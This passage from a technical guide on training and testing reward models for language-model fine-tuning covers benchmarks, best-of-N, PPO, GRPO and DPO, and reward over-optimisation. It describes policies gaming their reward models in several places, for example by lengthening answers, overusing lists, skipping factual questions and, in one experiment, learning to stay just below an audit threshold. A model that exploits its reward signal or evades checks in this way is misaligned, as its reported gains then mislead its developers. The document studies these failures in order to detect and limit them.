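Newer methods try to get the benefits of reasoning from ordinary preference pairs, or to turn verdicts into usable rewards. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains without written explanations by treating the reasoning as an unobserved step and reinforcing reasoning that makes the labelled preference more likely. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes the reasoning and a second uses it to give each response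 a scalar score. *RRC* (2026) has a generative model rank the responses and builds rewards from the ranking, because generative models are better at ranking than at scoring.

*RightDiff* (November 2026), one of the most recent papers on generative reward models, trains a model to base its verdict on the differences that matter. It compares this model with prompted judges including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which current models have long surpassed. Before training a generative reward model, a builder should therefore check whether it would beat a current model with a good prompt.

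Reasoning adds the most computation when the reward model is in use. To find the best of 16 responses, a scalar model processes each one once and generates no text. A generative model that compares two at a time needs at least 15 comparisons, which comes to 7,500 generated tokens at 500 tokens each. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that, and reinforcement learning repeats the process for thousands of prompts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two types to reduce this computation. For most builders, a scalar model is the practical choice for reinforcement learning on general chat. A generative model is easier to justify for labelling or filtering data, where each pair needs judging only once, and for mathematics or code that no verifier can check.

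## Testing the reward model before using it

A full reinforcement learning run takes a lot of compute, so builders first check the reward model for faults with smaller tests. A sensible order is held-out pairs from the same pipeline, independently labelled pairs, public benchmarks, best-of-N sampling with the real starting policy, and finally a short training run.

### Held-out pairs and independent labels

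Developers usually set aside a few thousand preference pairs for testing before they train the reward model, keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split. A reward model that ranks 95 percent of its training pairs correctly but only 70 percent of the held-out pairs has memorised much of its data. Measuring accuracy separately for each subject shows where the model needs more training data. The target accuracy is below 100 percent because some labels may be wrong. If a tenth of them are, a reward model that always prefers the better response scores only 90 percent.

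Held-out pairs from the same pipeline can't reveal that a reward model relies on a shortcut such as length or authorship, because the shortcut predicts their labels too. Detecting this requires pairs from outside the pipeline, ideally responses from the current policy to real users' prompts, labelled by people who haven't seen the existing labels. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 75 percent, the standard error is about two percentage points.

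*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that a small independent test set can reveal a lot about a reward model. In its test of stored user facts, the Skywork reward model was 52.9 percent accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 37.5 percent on pairs written by Gemini to 73.3 percent on pairs written by Claude. The researchers then removed the stored facts from the reward model's input and left the responses unchanged. It chose the answer that drew on those facts 20 percent of the time, down from 81 percent, so its preference came from the facts in the prompt and not from the wording of the answers.

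### What RewardBench 2 measures

Public benchmarks show how a reward model compares with others on the same examples. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a general test with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unpublished requests from chatbot users. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest reward.

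| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that they should decline |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
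| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other responses are right |

Guessing scores 25 percent in the first five domains. Picking the right response out of four is harder than comparing pairs. A reward model that ranks the right response above any one wrong response 80 percent of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones only 51 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than they did on the original RewardBench.

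The ties domain tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour of the rainbow":

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Both models score every right answer above the wrong one, "brown". In model A, the lowest-scoring right answer is 1.5 above "brown", which exceeds the 0.5 spread among the right answers. In model B, the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 3.5, so B loses marks. A policy trained with B would gain far more reward from changing "violet" to "red" than from changing "brown" to "violet".

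The final score is the plain average of the six domains, so each instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as a focus prompt. The instruction-following domain has only 160 prompts, so an accuracy of 40 percent there has a standard error of nearly four points. A builder should read the domain scores separately and ignore small differences between models.

### What the team learned from training reward models

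Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. They varied the starting model, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and used Tülu's 270,000 preference pairs, Skywork's earlier set of 80,000, or both. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination.

| Starting model | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
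| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not reported | not reported | 76.1 |

Combining the datasets gave the best average for every starting model, probably because the datasets have different strengths. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.4 percent on factuality when trained on Tülu's pairs and 62.5 percent when trained on Skywork's. On focus, it scored 76.2 percent with Tülu's pairs and 92.3 percent with Skywork's. The large gain for Qwen deserves some caution because more than half of its improvement over training on Skywork's pairs alone came from the 102 prompts in the ties domain.

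The starting model's abilities carry over to the reward model. The best Qwen reward models scored 71.6 percent in mathematics, slightly above the 69.9 percent of a Llama model ten times as large. Instruction tuning also helped. With both datasets, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on average, eight points below the instruction-tuned version.

Training for a second epoch often helped, contrary to common practice, and eight of the 18 best reward models were trained for two epochs. The benefit depended on the learning rate. With the Tülu SFT model and Tülu's pairs, one, two and three epochs gave scores of 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but 55.6, 52.9 and 49.8 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 3.5-point gain from the second epoch at the lower rate is probably real, because two reward models with the same listed settings differed by only 0.9 points.

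### Substance against style

A reward model with a good overall score can still favour polished writing over accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, received a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error received 4.66.

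RM-Bench turns this into a systematic test. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote both in most domains, which removes the authorship clue. The team produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

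- In three easy comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style.
- In three normal comparisons, the styles match.
- In three hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

In 2024, the reward model with the best average scored 89.0 percent on easy comparisons but 46.6 on hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. Newer models do far better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a hard score of 93.5 for an experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters. The smallest model in that family, with 0.6 billion, scores only 54.8. A high score shows that a model resists bias from length and Markdown, but it does not show resistance to other cues. No fixed test set can prove that a bias is gone, for reasons given in a later section.

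RM-Bench's correlation with policy performance was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, and came from only four reward models, though Liu and colleagues call it strong. The same comparison gave 0.21 for the original RewardBench.

### When users want different things

In both benchmarks, one response counts as best for everyone. Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark tests whether a reward model adjusts to the style that a prompt calls for. One of its 1,097 items has four explanations of armed robbery. A short, formal one is right when the prompt is for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one is right when it is about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the rankings stay the same.

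| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four chosen (%) | Same ranking for all paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |

These were the two best of 24 at choosing among four responses, and both failed about half the time. The much larger prompted model was no more accurate and far less stable. However, language models wrote the prompts after seeing the responses, and real users seldom describe the style they want so fully. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

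Often the prompt doesn't mention the user's preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) used 2,830 questions from people whose individual requirements were on record. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the person's requirements and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but for meeting the personal requirements, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

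Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9 percent. In the main test, the reward models' input contained only the question and the answers, which didn't show what the person wanted. The models probably beat chance because the chosen answers were also somewhat better in general, with helpfulness ratings around 4.9, compared with 4.4 for the others. Adding the person's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements recovered the loss and often improved on the original result.

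There is little evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. With only six models, correlations of that size easily arise by chance.

*UXBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, extends the test of personal preferences to multi-turn conversations. A product with varied users needs a test of this kind, preferably labelled with its own users' choices.

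### Current scores

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports some of the highest recent scores. Its method gives a general language model a packaged set of evaluation instructions. The table compares two versions of this method with a scalar Skywork model. JudgeBench is the correctness test described earlier.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
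| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5 27B) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5 122B) | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The experimental Skywork model averages 96.0 on RM-Bench. Precise instruction following is still a weakness, as the scalar Skywork model in the table scored only 66.3 percent on it in RewardBench 2. The general-purpose judges in the original RewardBench 2 results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, are now old, so a builder who wants a fair baseline should run a current model.

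### Best-of-N with the real starting policy

In this test, the reward model picks one of perhaps 16 responses from the starting policy to each of several hundred prompts. A verifier, an unrelated judge or people then compare its picks with random samples. On tasks with checkable answers, it helps to express the gain as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, if half of all samples are correct and 80 percent of prompts have at least one correct sample, perfect picks would raise accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. A reward model whose picks are correct 65 percent of the time has achieved half of that gain.

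A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its best-of-16 results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and chat. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87. The reward models ranged from very poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the result is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose between two good ones.

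When the team tried stronger models as generators, so many of the 16 candidate responses were correct that the choice between them revealed little about the reward model. Testing with a strong policy therefore needs prompts on which the policy sometimes fails. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which the most common answer was wrong on 32 percent of prompts. Choosing with a 2-billion-parameter scorer beat taking the most common answer by 10.8 points. An 8-billion-parameter scorer beat it by only 7.2 points, despite having a better benchmark score than the smaller scorer.

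### Why benchmark scores failed to predict reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from the Tülu 3 SFT model and used Tülu's prompts. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on Tülu's preference data had raised its average to 60.3.

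| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu starting model, Tülu's prompts included | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, trained on deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu starting model, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starting model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

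The benchmark identified the broken reward models but did not help distinguish among the nine in the first row. Their scores differed by 19 points but the resulting policies by only 1.2, and the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a better policy than the one that scored 68.7. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance was about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine runs.

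The reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on benchmarks and in best-of-16 sampling, yet the top scorer among them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained without Tülu's prompts also did worse, though by a smaller margin. Other benchmarks, including RM-Bench, showed the same pattern, so adding more benchmarks wouldn't have exposed the problem.

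Malik and colleagues conclude that a builder should take the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, not the checkpoint (the finished set of weights). The builder would apply its data and training method to their own SFT model and include the prompts planned for reinforcement learning. The evidence for the effect of a different model line comes from three reward models and one policy. The experiments don't explain the effect, which appeared even between Llama Instruct and Tülu, two models that descend from the same base model. But the drop was large, and retraining a reward model takes little compute compared with a failed reinforcement learning run.

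The reported PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, across several settings. They leave out any decline later in training, so reward models that look equal in the first row may differ in how long a builder can safely train against them.

### Accurate rewards that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the average squared distance of rewards from their mean across the policy's responses to one prompt.

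Suppose that a policy writes four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and that two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

In a simple form of policy-gradient training, each response has its own adjustable score, which sets its probability and changes at the rate

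probability × (reward − average reward).

For response 4, this is 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.515) = −0.004 with the flat model and 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.45) = −0.088 with the spread-out one. When the effects on all four responses are added up, average true quality at first rises about 26 times as fast with the spread-out model, even though it ranks the two best responses in the wrong order.

More training time wouldn't fully solve this, because the KL penalty limits how far small reward differences can move the policy. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy for the flat model raises average quality only from 0.50 to 0.54. The ideal policy for the spread-out model reaches 0.81, mostly by writing response 2. Without the penalty, the flat model would eventually lead the policy to write response 1 and reach a quality of 1.0.

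Multiplying all the flat model's rewards by 30 would remove the difference in this example, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still be flat on that scale if it separates good answers from gibberish by a wide margin but gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of the rewards for the policy's responses shrinks, the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 over the cube root of that variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times as long.

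To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models with different shares of on-policy pairs and built a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five, along with the compressed version and the true reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses (%) |
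|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed version was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. The compressed version partly explains the negative correlation, because the researchers built it to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Over longer runs, policies trained with the learned reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

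High reward variance alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. Among four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one increased its own reward the most but didn't produce the best policy, because the model was inaccurate. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can suit one policy but give nearly equal rewards to another's responses. Variance doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of responses. This helps explain why a benchmark can predict best-of-N results but fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning.

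After putting the candidate reward models on one scale, a builder can measure the variance of each model's rewards on the samples already generated for best-of-N. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also takes the policy into account when counting ranking errors. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. Under-rewarding a mediocre response can even help, because otherwise the policy may settle on it before finding a better one. Accuracy measures weighted this way usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

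### A short training run

The last test is a small version of the real run, with the same starting policy, prompts and KL penalty, because no test that takes less compute is reliable. The builder saves the policy at regular intervals and records its average reward, KL divergence and response length. An unrelated judge or a set of verifiers should also measure the quality of the answers at each checkpoint, because the reward rises in almost any run, whether or not the answers improve.

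*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily with both during policy training, but one policy kept improving while the other's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

Response length can give an early warning of problems with a reward model. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the policy's answers tended to get longer when it was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also gave the best results on a chat test that adjusts for style. They describe RewardBench scores as a useful but unreliable guide, and think it matters more how easily the policy can exploit the reward model.

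A short run can miss faults that appear only after the policy has moved further from its starting point. The test should therefore continue until the KL divergence is close to what the builder expects in the full run, even if the test uses fewer prompts.

Builders who have already trained policies with related reward models may be able to predict part of the result of training with a new one. *PoEM* (2026) combines such policies to approximate the one the new reward model would produce. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it combined policies trained with five smaller reward models from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the real trained policy than a second training run was. The combination also matched the full gain in reward, but the reward model under test measures that gain, so people or an unrelated judge still have to check whether the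 answers improved.

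## Optimising a language model against the reward model

Once a reward model has passed its tests, a builder can use it to choose among the policy's responses or to train the policy. The builder can also train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using DPO.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the extra computation is repeated for every request. Best-of-16, for example, generates 16 responses and runs the reward model on each. Scoring can still be faster than other ways of choosing a response. Zhu and colleagues compared their CodeScaler reward model with a method that writes and runs unit tests. To choose among eight programs, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and the unit-test method took 3.20 seconds, with similar quality.

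A builder can avoid sampling N responses to every query by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses from one round of sampling. With 10,000 prompts and an N of 16, the policy writes 160,000 responses, and supervised fine-tuning on the best response to each prompt teaches it to write similar answers on the first attempt. This is simple and stable, but the policy trains only on responses it could already write.

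### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

To apply the KL penalty, whose strength is β, training often subtracts it from the reward of each response:

reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy).

If a response is 20 times as likely as under the starting policy, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0, and a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses.

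One update of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses, often eight, to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every response.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.
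4. A gradient step makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated policy writes responses to the next batch.

Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary per-prompt offset in Bradley-Terry rewards. But dividing by the standard deviation can let noise in the reward model drive the update. If four responses score within 0.01 of one another, their advantages are as large as if they had differed by a whole point.

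PPO differs mainly in the third step. It trains another network, the value model, to predict the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. PPO also takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so it clips the objective. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20 percent, pushing it further in the same direction does not improve the objective. A PPO run with a KL penalty takes a lot of memory because it needs the policy, the starting policy, the reward model and the value model.

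### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Solving it for the reward gives

r = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore use this expression in the Bradley-Terry loss instead of a reward model's score and train the policy on the pairs. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The implied rewards are 0.23 and −0.23, so p is 0.61, and training continues to push the rewards apart.

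Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the policy and a frozen copy of it, and the policy generates nothing during training. But DPO learns only from responses that already have labels, whereas a separate reward model can score new responses as the policy generates them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The reward model scored 307,200 new responses in each run, far more than most teams could pay people to judge.

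PPO requires more computation than DPO and has more settings to tune, and the policy can exploit the reward model. The extra work doesn't always improve the results. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO with well-matched reward models did about as well as DPO.

DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates from DPO and similar methods rise and then fall as the policy moves away from its starting point. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent this and may have made it worse.

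### Reward models beside verifiers

Recent language models differ in how much their training relies on reward models. Wang, Du and colleagues report that Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 use DPO before a final reinforcement learning stage with verifiable rewards and no reward model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade models go through RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, then separate stages with verifiers for instructions, mathematics and code, and a final stage for software engineering. The table covers the first two stages for the 8-billion-parameter model.

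| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | After training with the instruction verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

RLHF improved the model's performance on code and mathematics even though Wang and colleagues had excluded prompts on both. They attribute the improvement to less repetition and wordiness, which left more of the token limit for useful reasoning. They excluded the mathematics prompts because including them had lowered the AIME score by 2 percent in an early experiment. They took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

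The fall of 20 points on IFEval shows why a reward model shouldn't be the only judge of a checkable rule. But a verifier alone ignores the quality of the writing. For the models that always reason before answering, the team therefore combined the two signals. A response that breaks the instruction gets 0, and one that follows it gets

1 + sigmoid(z),

where z is the reward model's score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An average response that obeys a 50-word limit gets 1.5, and one that is a standard deviation better gets 1.73. No amount of polish can make up for going over the limit.

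A reward model can also replace a verifier where no good tests exist. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 generated programming problems without tests to their 24,000 verified ones and used CodeScaler to score the answers to all of them. The policy's average score rose only slightly, from 38.6 to 39.6, but training on test results could not have used the added problems at all. Code that failed an initial syntax check got a reward of 0. Valid code always got a positive reward, log(1 + e^r), where r is the reward model's score, so the policy couldn't gain by writing broken code that the reward model scored highly.

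### How over-optimisation was first measured

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the starting point for measuring it. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against them. They then used the gold model to check whether the policies' responses had really improved.

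The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b have different values for the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset this improvement.

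With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-N curve is 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, the curve peaks at an N of about 147.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

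With these values, best-of-16 already achieves 90 percent of the possible gain, and going far past the peak does limited harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit well when they tested it at N = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. If b falls to 0.4, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 20 and a gold score of 1.79, so a slightly more robust reward model can support much longer training.

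In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same as reward models got larger while b fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

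Gao and colleagues think quality declines mainly because the policy produces responses unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training pairs, but the policy can keep lengthening its answers well past the point where that holds. Random errors can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in quality. Half the apparent gain is false, but quality doesn't decline as the reward rises.

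Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a builder can't use the KL divergence at the best-of-N peak as the limit for a reinforcement learning run.

### What recent work changes

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, based on a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain for that model, but growth is slow under both.

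The theory behind the curve treats optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose quality follows a normal distribution. The gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the useful K. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule indicates how a KL limit should grow with the data, not what it should be. The experiments also reweighted or selected existing responses and trained no policy.

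With current methods, the gold score may level off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues used two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models as the gold standard and a small KL penalty of 0.005. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370 and stayed flat to step 600, while the reward kept rising. They measure the false part of the gain as

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in reward),

with both gains in standard deviations. If the reward rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, the false share is 40 percent. At the end of training it was 41 to 66 percent, depending on the policy and the reward model.

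A policy can get much worse in some areas even when its average score stays flat. One group of policies left 67 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, compared with 10 percent before training.

### Stopping early and limiting the KL divergence

The most direct way to limit over-optimisation is to stop optimising when the score from an independent evaluator stops improving. The evaluator needs to be independent of the reward model in its training data as well as its weights. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test, and also with a prompted language model that had not been trained on those data. The prompted model's scores showed more over-optimisation.

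An independent evaluator can also score some responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the reward for a random share of responses with the gold score, minus a penalty if the reward had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so the penalty when checking 20 percent of responses was a tenth of that when checking 2 percent. The more frequent checks raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points, though part of this gain may come from using the better score more often. Random checks worked as well as checks targeted at suspicious responses, and with targeted checks there was an early sign that policies were learning to stay just below the threshold.

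A KL penalty has a less certain effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement away from the initial model but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on other settings. In the rent-seeking experiments, the gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with a penalty of 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. Both results suggest that the penalty limits over-optimisation but doesn't improve the reward model.

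The need for such measures depends on the reward model. When Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty, training stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the batch extended this to 550 steps, and squeezing the rewards into the range −1 to 1 extended it to 950. The ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, though the second change slightly lowered the style-adjusted score. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the ArenaHard score was a point higher without them.

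### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models score one response 2, 2 and 2, and another 3, 3 and 0. Both average 2, but subtracting the standard deviation leaves the first at 2 and lowers the second to 0.6. This discourages the policy from exploiting responses that only some models score highly. The models need a common zero point for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair near zero.

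There were two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In one, the members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each member had its own pretraining run. The table shows how often the best-of-64 summary beat an ordinary one, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single, on average | 85.3 |
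| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

Simply averaging the five scores worked about as well as the more cautious ways of combining them. In reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members were pretrained separately also gave better results for a given KL divergence, and the evaluator's score declined less often.

Ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't remove it, because they help only when their members disagree. When the team trained an assistant with an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data. The five reward models in the ensemble all made the same mistake on responses unlike their training data, so their agreement wasn't evidence that the responses were good.

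Pretraining each reward model separately is too expensive for most builders. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper options, including several output layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters), and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In one comparison it cites, the adapters were more effective than the separate output layers. But all these options share pretraining, which made the members of the weaker ensembles in the table too similar.

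### Retraining on fresh responses

Retraining the reward model on new labels addresses the cause more directly. People or a judge label the policy's new responses, and the next reward model learns from the kinds of answer that the previous one misjudged. Gao and colleagues predicted that covering the same total distance d in k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stayed the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four.

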